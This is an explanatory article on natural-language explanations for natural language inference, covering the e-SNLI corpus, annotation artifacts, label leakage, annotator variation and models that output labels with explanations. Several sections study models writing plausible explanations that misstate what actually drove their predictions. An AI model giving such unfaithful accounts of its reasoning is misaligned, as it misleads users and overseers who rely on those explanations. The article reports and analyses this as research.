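# Natural-language explanations for natural language inference: e-SNLI, NILE and whether generated explanations are faithful

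## Natural language inference and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and takes the premise as true. It labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Researchers have long used this task, also called recognising textual entailment, to test how well a program handles meaning, partly because other problems, such as question answering and summarisation, reduce to it.

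*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added a written reason to every pair in a large NLI corpus. One pair has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and a crowd worker gave the reason "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Such a sentence is called an *explanation*, or in many papers a "rationale". Models soon learned to produce explanations beside their labels. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer, although readers who see the two together will tend to assume they do.

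### The SNLI corpus

The pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with 570,152 examples. The best earlier hand-labelled sets each held fewer than a thousand, far too few to train a neural network.

Bowman and colleagues took their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Each worker had to write all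 three, so the labels were balanced. Workers also wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they had already been given.

The captions resolve an ambiguity in earlier collections about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences report the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. In SNLI, both sentences describe the same scene. One adult could hold a stick while another walks off with nothing, so the label for the stick pair is correct only because this convention makes both sentences about the same person.

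Four more workers labelled each pair in about a tenth of the corpus. At least three of the five votes agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. Neutral pairs drew the most disagreement, with a Fleiss kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for contradiction. The five votes covered all three labels for a premise about a smiling costumed woman with an umbrella and the hypothesis that a happy woman is wearing a fairy costume.

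### Right labels without the premise

People who write hypotheses quickly for pay fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much those habits reveal about the labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus that draws on more genres of text, it got about 53%.

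The authors call the patterns behind this result *annotation artifacts*. To find them they scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is high when a word and a label turn up together more often than chance would have it. Entailed hypotheses favour generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones add a modifier ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. Contradictions lean on "nobody" and "no", on "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and on "cat", probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Some of these habits may go back to the instructions, where the sample entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and the sample neutral sentence ends in a purpose clause. Length is a cue as well: half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

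Full NLI models seem to use the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of the three models they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may come from pairs that are inherently harder, but probably not all of it does. Deleting the easy pairs would not fix the corpus. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would remain mostly in the other two classes and become a new cue for them. The individual pairs are also correct (a dog *is* an animal), and only their distribution is skewed.

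The problem also appears when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. A 2024 follow-up, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses from GPT-4. Some test sets released after SNLI are less vulnerable. For example, hypothesis-only models do poorly on the test set in *Adversarial NLI* (2019).

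A classifier can give the correct label for a bad reason. With the stick pair, for example, a hypothetical classifier might have learned to associate the word "empty-handed" with contradiction (the word is not among the published cues). It would answer "contradiction" without using the premise, and would give the same answer if the premise said that the adult holds nothing. Suppose a second component of the same system has learned from e-SNLI how people explain labels. It reads both sentences and the chosen label, and it writes that holding a stick implies using hands, so the adult is not empty-handed. The label is correct and the explanation matches the human one, but the explanation is false as an account of what the classifier did, because the classifier did not use the information about the stick.

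Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another, with the same kind of encoder, to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, they counted 66 correct labels but only 6.83 correct explanations, including partial credit. Artifacts evidently help much less with explanations than with labels. This check would not detect the imagined system, though, because its explanation component has access to the premise and only its label component does not use it.

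### Faithful and plausible

Much of the vocabulary for this situation comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The stick explanation is very plausible but unfaithful.

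Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators that learn from human explanations and then comment on a model's decisions. These generators are trained to produce text like what people write, so plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Narang and colleagues, who trained a model to explain its own answers, warned that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" (quoted in Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's 2020 paper *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*).

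A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than an obviously bad one, because the more convincing it is, the less reason people have to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned.

They therefore argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, and if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance. The human explanations in e-SNLI give reasons why a label is right, but a given model may have chosen that label for other reasons, or chosen another label. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020),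 in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, show that using human explanations as references can reward the wrong output. Suppose the correct label is A and the model predicts B. A score such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference, will be higher if the model argues for A, even though it predicted B. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, add that two models could not share one set of reference explanations, because the same change to an input may affect one model and not the other.

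An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer.

Readers do catch some bad explanations by comparing them with the model's output, for example when an explanation supports "neutral" but the model's label is "contradiction". The warning is about relying on whether an explanation is convincing, which is a different test.

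Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Critics usually call an explanation method unfaithful once they find an input on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. Any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so such inputs will always exist, and a standard that every method fails can't help anyone choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, a classifier might rely on "empty-handed" wherever that word occurs and compare the two sentences properly everywhere else. Explanations that describe such a comparison would be accurate for most pairs and false for the few containing that word, and a useful measure would identify those few.

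This seems right, but Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to others to define the measure, and a graded notion also requires someone to decide how much faithfulness is enough. Even if explanations are faithful on average over thousands of cases, that does little to help a defendant whose case is one of the exceptions.

### Post-hoc explanations, and two questions about faithfulness

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts *post-hoc* explanations with transparency, where people can understand the model itself. In work on written explanations, a post-hoc explanation is one that a system produces after making a decision and that the decision does not depend on. A language model generates a post-hoc explanation after the label, so the explanation cannot change the label. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating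 Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) represents these two orders as y ⊕ ε and ε ⊕ y, where y is the label, ε is the explanation and ⊕ joins two strings.

A post-hoc explanation can be faithful. The imagined stick classifier could have explained its decision with the sentence "The hypothesis contains 'empty-handed', which usually goes with contradiction." That sentence would have been accurate even though it had no effect on the decision. Most readers would find it a poor reason, so it would be faithful but not plausible.

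Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore separate two questions that the word "faithful" tends to run together:

1. Does the explanation report what influenced the decision? They call this *explanatory* faithfulness.
2. Does the decision depend on the explanation? *Causal* faithfulness adds this requirement.

A system can satisfy the second requirement only if the explanation comes before the label. The first question makes sense for either order.

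The answers can differ in both directions. For the frank sentence about "empty-handed", the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The reverse can happen when one model writes an explanation and another predicts the label from it without seeing the premise or the hypothesis. The label then depends on the explanation by construction. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model which explains before it labels must already have settled, implicitly, on a label to explain. If the first model settled on contradiction because of "empty-handed" and then wrote about sticks and hands, the explanation determines the label but omits the cue.

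Even when a single model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer may not depend on that reasoning at all. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of built-in interpretability remains unproven until someone tests it. They cite attention, the weights with which a network combines parts of its input. Researchers had presented attention as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that view.

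### What a sentence can express and a highlight cannot

Much of the work on faithfulness concerned a simpler kind of explanation, the *highlight*, which is a set of input words marked as important for the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) shows one e-SNLI pair with both a highlight and a written explanation. In the premise, a white race dog is running on a track, and in the hypothesis it is running around its yard. The written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". That fact appears in neither sentence, so a highlight cannot supply it. In the stick pair, marking "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" identifies the relevant words but leaves out the fact that holding something occupies a hand.

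Highlights also don't show the direction of an inference. Camburu and colleagues give the example of the marked words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". From these words, one can't tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it has even paired the right words. Direction matters in NLI because "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first.

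An advantage of highlights is that researchers can check them against the model. A highlight is *sufficient* if the marked words alone lead to the same prediction, and *comprehensive* if the model no longer makes that prediction once they are removed. If the imagined classifier came with a highlight on "holds" and "stick", the highlight would fail the second test, because the classifier still answers "contradiction" with both words deleted. The method does have weaknesses. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg note that it assumes each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, an assumption they do not endorse.

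A written explanation makes no such definite claim. The phrase "using hands" does not occur in the stick pair, so it cannot be deleted, and Hase and colleagues observe that evaluations designed for highlights do not suit text from outside the input. An explanation may also name all the words that mattered but get the relation between them wrong, or describe the right influence in words that a simple text search will miss. Researchers have had to test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by inserting a word that changes the label and checking whether the new explanation mentions it.

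## How the e-SNLI explanations were collected

Camburu and colleagues paid 6,325 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to explain why the existing label for each SNLI sentence pair was correct. Models trained on these explanations reproduce the workers' habits, including some of their common phrases.

### Highlight first, then write

Workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label together, and first highlighted the words they thought essential to the label. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For an entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that highlighting words in the hypothesis was optional. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because it brings in something that the premise leaves open and because Camburu and colleagues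 wanted to stop workers from mixing up the two sentences.

The worker then wrote an explanation using the highlighted words. At least half of them had to appear with the same spelling, because a stricter rule might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to include words that the worker had not highlighted, to show how the highlighted words are connected. In the stick example, "implies using hands" makes that connection. The web page rejected any text shorter than three tokens (roughly, words) and any copy of the premise or the hypothesis.

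Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which means little to someone who has not read the pair. They also encouraged workers to pass over whatever the two sentences share and explain the less obvious parts. How much a worker had to cover depended on the label as well:

| Label | Required highlights | What a correct explanation covers | Reported error rate |
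|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise | 19.55% |
| Neutral | Hypothesis only | At least one element | 7.26% |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | At least one element | 9.38% |

One entailment pair in e-SNLI has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck." The touching is the only part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't state, and the worker explained it by writing "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." In a neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker wrote "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", though either half would have been enough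 to justify the label.

Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The preprint of their paper gives an average of 860 explanations per worker, which would total more than five million for a corpus of 570,152 pairs. The NeurIPS proceedings version gives an average of 86, which is clearly the right figure and would total about 544,000. Both versions report a standard deviation of 403. With a mean of 86, a standard deviation that large is possible only if at least one worker wrote nearly 2,000 explanations, so a few workers' habits may strongly influence the data.

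### Templates and errors

Some workers passed all the checks without explaining anything by pasting the sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs, "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment, or "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, along with others such as "[hypothesis] is a rephrasing of [premise]" and the bare sentences. They filled in the templates for each pair and compared the results with the worker's explanation. If the edit distance (the number of small changes, such as inserting or deleting a character, needed to turn one text into the other) was below 10, they discarded the explanation and had the pair annotated again. They did this for 11% of the dataset.

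To measure quality, they graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation that gave *k* of the *n* required arguments scored *k*/*n*, and an uninformative one counted as incorrect. They later graded model output in the same way. In one example from the model output, the premise has three young men in hoods standing in a street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis has three hood-wearing people posing for a picture. An explanation that only pointed out that young men are people scored 0.33, because it gave one of the three required arguments. The error rates in the table therefore measure lost credit, and many of the explanations that contributed to the 19.55% rate on entailment may have been incomplete rather than worthless.

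Entailment has the highest rate by far, and the coverage rule explains much of this. One good reason was enough for a neutral or contradictory pair but often covered only part of an entailed one, and workers paid by the piece had an incentive to keep their answers short. Camburu and colleagues add that many entailed hypotheses are almost a subset of the premise. If the premise says that a man in a red hat is asleep on a bench and the hypothesis says that a man is asleep, a worker can do little more than repeat the hypothesis.

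The e-SNLI paper gives a total error rate of 9.62%, which does not fit its separate rates for the three labels. Because Bowman and colleagues balanced the labels in SNLI, the total should be close to the plain average of the three rates, which is 12.06%. For the total to be 9.62%, entailment pairs could make up at most 19% of the sample, whereas they should make up about a third of a random sample of 1,000. The preprint and the proceedings print the same four numbers, and neither explains the gap. One of the figures may be a misprint, or the total may come from a different count. The ranking of the labels is probably right, but the total could well be nearer 12%.

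### How the wording carries the label

Camburu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It was right on 96.83% of the SNLI test set, compared with 84.01% for a network with the same kind of encoder that read the premise and hypothesis instead. The explanation-only classifier did better because the people who wrote the explanations had already seen the labels.

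In e-SNLI, workers mostly wrote explanations that reveal the label even to someone who hasn't seen the sentence pair. For example, "A woman is in the park" contradicts "There is no person in the park." If a worker explains that there can't be "no person in the park" if a woman is there, a reader can tell from the explanation alone that the label is contradiction. The worker could instead have written "A woman is a person", but this doesn't reveal the label, because it explains equally well why the same premise entails "A person is in the park."

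The task encouraged this, because someone who has to say why two sentences stand in a certain relation will tend to name the relation. The request for self-contained explanations made this more likely. So annotators wrote that one thing "does not imply" another for neutral pairs, and that someone can't do two things at once for contradictions. Single words don't always reveal the label, however. The stick explanation contains "implies" although its label is contradiction, and only the ending, "so it is not empty-handed", makes the label clear.

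The template filter did little about this, because it removed only explanations that did little more than copy one or both sentences. For the swing pair, a worker might have written, "Just because a woman stands behind a child doesn't mean she is the mother." That is a good explanation and differs from the filled-in template by far more than ten edits, but it still has the frame "Just because X doesn't mean Y", which indicates a neutral label whatever X and Y are.

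The kind of reason people give also varies with the label. *LiTEx* (2025) introduced a taxonomy of eight kinds of reasoning and applied it to the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs. Six kinds rely on the text, such as the meaning of a word, the structure of a sentence, or the absence of something from the premise, and two rely on world knowledge. Explanations that point to something the premise does not mention appear mostly with neutral pairs, and those that point to a logical conflict appear with contradictions. Arguments from word meaning or sentence structure appear mainly with entailment, while world knowledge is used with all three labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in two datasets whose annotators had chosen the labels themselves. Some of the link between explanation and label must therefore come from the inference task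 itself, and would remain under a different protocol.

The explanation reveals the label, which researchers call label leakage. The signal may lie in set phrases, in content or in both, and the 96.83% figure does not show how much each contributes. Label leakage complicates any test that scores an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the label.

### Justifying a label that someone else chose

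The workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations received sentence pairs that other people had already written and labeled. Camburu and colleagues asked them to explain why each label was correct, without asking whether they agreed with it. Some workers must have defended labels they would not have picked, since the people who checked SNLI's labels had often disagreed.

The explanations are poor evidence of how people decide whether one sentence follows from another, because the people who wrote them did not make that decision. They are even weaker evidence of how a model decides, since no model took part.

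*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation *ecologically valid* if the same annotator provides both the label and the explanation. The explanations in e-SNLI do not meet this definition. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, describe an alternative, LiveNLI. They took 122 pairs from MultiNLI, nearly all of which had divided earlier annotators, and asked 48 native English speakers to choose one or more labels and explain each choice. They collected at least ten responses per pair and 1,415 explanations in total.

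Annotators often disagreed, even on the twelve pairs with unanimous MultiNLI labels, and they gave legitimate reasons for the labels that differed from the original. Some were answering different questions. One premise says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis says that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, while others accepted that it was and asked whether his stance was the reason. A worker given a single label for this pair would have had no reason to show that the hypothesis makes two claims.

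*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) is probably too generous in describing explanations collected in this way as capturing reasoning at the time of labelling rather than "retrospective rationalization". In LiveNLI, people explained their labels after picking them, and someone can rationalise their own choice as easily as a stranger's. Ecological validity removes one source of mismatch, because the writer held the view that the explanation defends, but it does not establish that the stated reason produced the choice.

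### Several valid explanations for one pair

The three explanations for each validation and test pair show how much people's explanations differ when the label is fixed. Camburu and colleagues scored the third explanation against the first two with BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, and got only 22.51. Their first model scored 22.40, although human graders accepted only about a third of its explanations, so they concluded that BLEU was unreliable here. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, found that the longest explanation of a validation pair averages about 18.3 tokens and the shortest about 9.1. BLEU works tolerably for translation because the source text limits what a correct translation can say, and in his view an inference pair limits its explanations much less. He proposes replacing free text with explanations derived from formal proofs, which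 a program could compare reliably. The drawback is lower coverage, since he considers it realistic to obtain proofs for at least 20,000 existing pairs, a small fraction of e-SNLI.

Low word overlap could mean that people phrase the same reason differently. The taxonomy in *LiTEx* was meant to classify explanations by their reasoning rather than their wording, and two annotators who applied it independently agreed closely (a kappa of 0.862). Of the 1,002 pairs, 613 (61.2%) had explanations of more than one kind. In one example, two workers highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one argued that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

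The share with more than one kind of reasoning was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Workers also left out required arguments most often for entailment, which may be connected. If an entailment needs three arguments and each of three workers gives a different one, the taxonomy counts their reasoning as varied, even though all three might have agreed on the full list. Some of the categories are also very similar. "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" as a matter of word meaning, but few people would call those different reasons.

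Jiang and colleagues used a stricter definition and got a much lower figure. They counted two explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, and found such differences between explanations for the same label in 16 of their 122 pairs, about 13%. In one pair, the speaker is sick of winter and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer. The two percentages come from different corpora and definitions, so they don't establish how common real differences in reasoning are, but both show that some pairs have more than one correct explanation.

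Some of the variety is error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng et al. (2024) devised a way to separate error from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs that were known to cause disagreement and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. A month or more later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. Writers approved 88.57% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three annotators approved 82.82%. Weber-Genzel et al. count a label as an error if no writer approved their own explanation for it. By that standard, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label.

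Whether an explanation counts as an error depends on who judges it. One premise says that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction, explaining that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably after noticing that the lowest price does not determine the highest, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Agreement on the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own mistakes, and to 0.69 after peer review, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise is expected because peer review removes readings that only one person holds. Even so, an average of 1.28 labels per pair remained after peer review.

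Annotators who disagree about the label may still reason alike. Hong and colleagues applied the *LiTEx* categories to LiveNLI and VariErr and found cases where two people both pointed out that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. In VariErr, agreement on the kind of reasoning was 0.76 where all four annotators chose the same label and 0.50 where they used all three labels. (The paper calls the VariErr explanations model-generated at one point, but people wrote them.) Individual annotators also favored different kinds of reasoning. One LiveNLI annotator relied on everyday inferences about the world in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%.

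Such preferences are stable enough to identify individual annotators, as Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They represented each VariErr label and explanation as a vector, removed the part that reflected the sentence pair, and trained a classifier to identify which of the four annotators had written it. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time with a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time with the average of 50 annotations by the same person. If e-SNLI's workers had similar habits, a model trained on the corpus will have learned the style of its most prolific writers as well as the content of their explanations.

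### Explanations written by models

Because human-written explanations are expensive to collect, several groups have asked whether language models could write them instead. The first results were mixed. Jiang and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 label and explain pairs from LiveNLI and the related ChaosNLI set. One author judged the explanations for 35 pairs and found that only about 60% were plausible and also supported the label the model had chosen. The generated explanations were also less varied than the human ones.

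*LiTEx* reports a similar lack of range in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which received each e-SNLI pair with its label and wrote several explanations. A program then placed all the explanations on a two-dimensional map, with similar texts close together. The area spanned by a model's explanations contained all the human ones for 1.7% to 4.0% of the pairs, or 10.7% to 17.8% when the prompt included the eight categories with an example of each. These percentages are rough because reducing texts to two dimensions distorts the distances between them. Still, they suggest that a model prompted without the categories writes variations on a few reasons and misses others that people think of.

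For some purposes the lack of range may not matter much. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how a hundred people's labels for a pair would be distributed. They gave Llama 3 four annotators' labels for each pair, along with either the annotators' explanations or ones the model had written for the same labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual distributions (0 is a perfect match) was 0.238 with human explanations, 0.234 with generated ones, and 0.259 with no labels or explanations. When no human labels were available, the model supplied one explanation for each of the three possible labels, and the divergence rose to 0.295, although some other measures improved.

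The content of the explanations mattered, since predictions got much worse when Chen and colleagues swapped in explanations from unrelated pairs that argued for the same label. Their quality seemed to matter less. A human annotator marked which of the generated explanations for 100 pairs were accurate and gave a relevant reason for a label. Predictions were at least as good with the rejected explanations as with the accepted ones, possibly because the rejected ones were more varied. A generated explanation can therefore help estimate how people will vote even when a reader would not accept it as a reason for the label.

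## Models that predict a label and write an explanation

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues used e-SNLI to train neural networks to predict a label and write an explanation for it, in two different orders. In *predict-then-explain*, the system chooses a label and then explains it. In *explain-then-predict*, it writes an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation. Most later systems are variations on one of these designs, using pre-trained language models instead of the 2018 networks.

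### Label first

For predict-then-explain, Camburu and colleagues took InferSent, an existing NLI network, and added a component that writes text. The result, e-InferSent, works in four steps:

1. An encoder goes through the premise in both directions and turns it into a vector *u* of 4,096 numbers. It turns the hypothesis into a vector *v* in the same way.
2. The system joins these into one longer vector, *f* = [*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|, *u* ⊙ *v*]. The third part holds the absolute difference between *u* and *v* at each position, and the fourth holds their product at each position.
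3. A small classifier computes a probability for each of the three labels from *f*.
4. A decoder writes the explanation one word at a time, starting from the label as its first word. It receives *f* at the start and again at every step.

During training the decoder starts from the correct label, and at test time it starts from the label that the classifier chose. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

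L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Each loss is a negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct label or to the annotator's words. The explanation loss adds up over all the words in the explanation, so it is much larger than the label loss, and the weight α compensates for this. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and several decoder sizes. They chose α = 0.6 and the decoder size that together gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

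Over five training runs, e-InferSent labelled 83.96% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for InferSent, so generating explanations barely reduced accuracy. The explanations were poor, however. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit as they had for the crowd workers. They counted only the 80 pairs that the model labelled correctly, because an explanation that argues for the wrong label cannot be right. The explanations for those pairs earned 34.68% of the possible credit.

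In this design, the explanation cannot affect the label. The classifier and the decoder both receive *f*, but they may use different parts of it, like the imagined system that labels the stick pair from "empty-handed" and then writes about hands. For the pair about three young men in hoods who face a camera, e-InferSent wrongly chose neutral and explained that men in the middle of a street need not be posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues comment that the network chose neutral because it left out the camera. The explanation does leave out the camera, but the classifier may have chosen neutral for a different reason.

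### Explanation first

Camburu and colleagues trained the two networks of the explain-then-predict system separately. The first has the encoder and decoder of e-InferSent but no classifier, and generates an explanation without being given a label. The second predicts the label from the explanation alone. This only works because e-SNLI explanations usually indicate their label, as shown by the second network's 96.83% accuracy on explanations written by people. It does much worse on generated ones, probably because many of them support the wrong label.

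Camburu and colleagues also built a version with attention, which lets the decoder weight individual words of the two sentences as it writes.

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-InferSent (label first) | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explanation first, no attention | 81.59% | 49.8% | 24.14 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

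The explanation scores again come from the first 100 test pairs. Camburu and colleagues presumably left out the wrongly labelled pairs here too, although they say so only for e-InferSent.

Label accuracy fell by about two points and the explanation score nearly doubled when the explanation was written first, but the order may not be the main reason. e-InferSent had to learn two tasks, and Camburu and colleagues selected it for its labels. They trained and selected the other two systems only for their explanations. e-InferSent also lacked attention, which accounts for about half of the gap between the explanation scores of 34.68% and 64.27%.

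Camburu and colleagues conclude that when explain-then-predict gives a correct label, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. The label does depend on the explanation in this system, but the explanations from the version with attention earned less than two-thirds of the possible credit, so the label network must often have reached the right label from a faulty explanation. In one pair, three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis says they are putting out a fire inside it. The version without attention wrote that the fact that three firemen are "putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. This explanation earned no credit, but the system correctly chose the label neutral. The frame "The fact that … doesn't imply …" is enough to suggest neutral whatever fills the gaps, and the first network might have chosen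 that frame because of a cue in the hypothesis. The designers of NILE, a 2020 system that writes a candidate explanation for each label, also criticized explain-then-predict.

### Explanations written from the hypothesis alone

Camburu and colleagues intended the hypothesis-only test to show that spurious cues are of little use for writing explanations. On 100 test pairs, the model produced 66 correct labels and 6.83 correct explanations. They concluded that correct explanations are about ten times harder to produce from spurious cues than correct labels are.

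That ratio exaggerates the difference between labels and explanations. A random guess among three labels is right a third of the time, whereas a random sentence is almost never a correct explanation. Networks that saw the premise also often failed to write good explanations. On the same 100 pairs, e-InferSent got 80 labels right and earned about 27.7 points for its explanations (34.68% of 80). Without the premise, the score for labels was 83% as high and the score for explanations was 25% as high. Cues in the hypothesis still help much less with explanations, but the difference is closer to threefold than tenfold.

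Given this result, a correct explanation is fairly good evidence that the network that generated it used the premise. It is weaker evidence that the label depended on the premise, because in e-InferSent a separate classifier predicts the label, and in explain-then-predict the second network may need only the explanation's sentence template.

### Four ways to combine labels and explanations

By 2020, pre-trained language models wrote far more fluent explanations, and researchers had connected the explanations to labels in several ways. Hase and colleagues sorted these designs by whether the generator is given a label, and by whether the explanation serves as input to a classifier or only as an extra training target for a model that also predicts labels.

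CAGE, introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), uses explanations as input. The researchers collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and called the collection CoS-E. They trained the language model GPT to write an explanation from a question and its answer choices. A second model, BERT, then chose an answer using the question and the explanation.

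Rajani and colleagues call this "reasoning", because GPT has not seen an answer when it writes. They also tried giving GPT the answer first, which they call "rationalization". People who saw only the explanation could guess the answer 42% of the time with either kind. The two kinds of explanation were often identical or differed only in word order or in one answer choice, so readers evidently can't tell from the wording whether an explanation came before or after the answer.

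In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to output the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. The resulting model, WT5, needs no separate classifier or weighted loss. In one pair, the premise is that a person is getting ready to roll a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is that a person is napping on the couch. WT5 output the label "contradiction" and the explanation that nobody can do both at the same time. Because the label comes first, the explanation cannot affect it, as with e-InferSent.

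In ST ("serial-task") models, a classifier receives the explanation, while in MT ("multi-task") models the explanation is only a training target. RE ("reasoning") and RA ("rationalizing") follow Rajani and colleagues' distinction. Hase and colleagues built all four combinations with T5-Base (about 220 million parameters) and trained them on a tenth of SNLI.

| Design | What the generator sees | Role of the explanation | Earlier or parallel system | SNLI test accuracy |
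|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-RE | The sentence pair | Input to a classifier | CAGE | 87.67% |
| ST-RA | The pair and each possible label | Input to a classifier | One version of NILE | 87.69% |
| MT-RE | The pair | Extra training target | None | 88.44% |
| MT-RA | The pair and the predicted label | Extra training target | e-InferSent, WT5 | 87.98% |
| No explanations | – | – | T5-Base | 88.14% |

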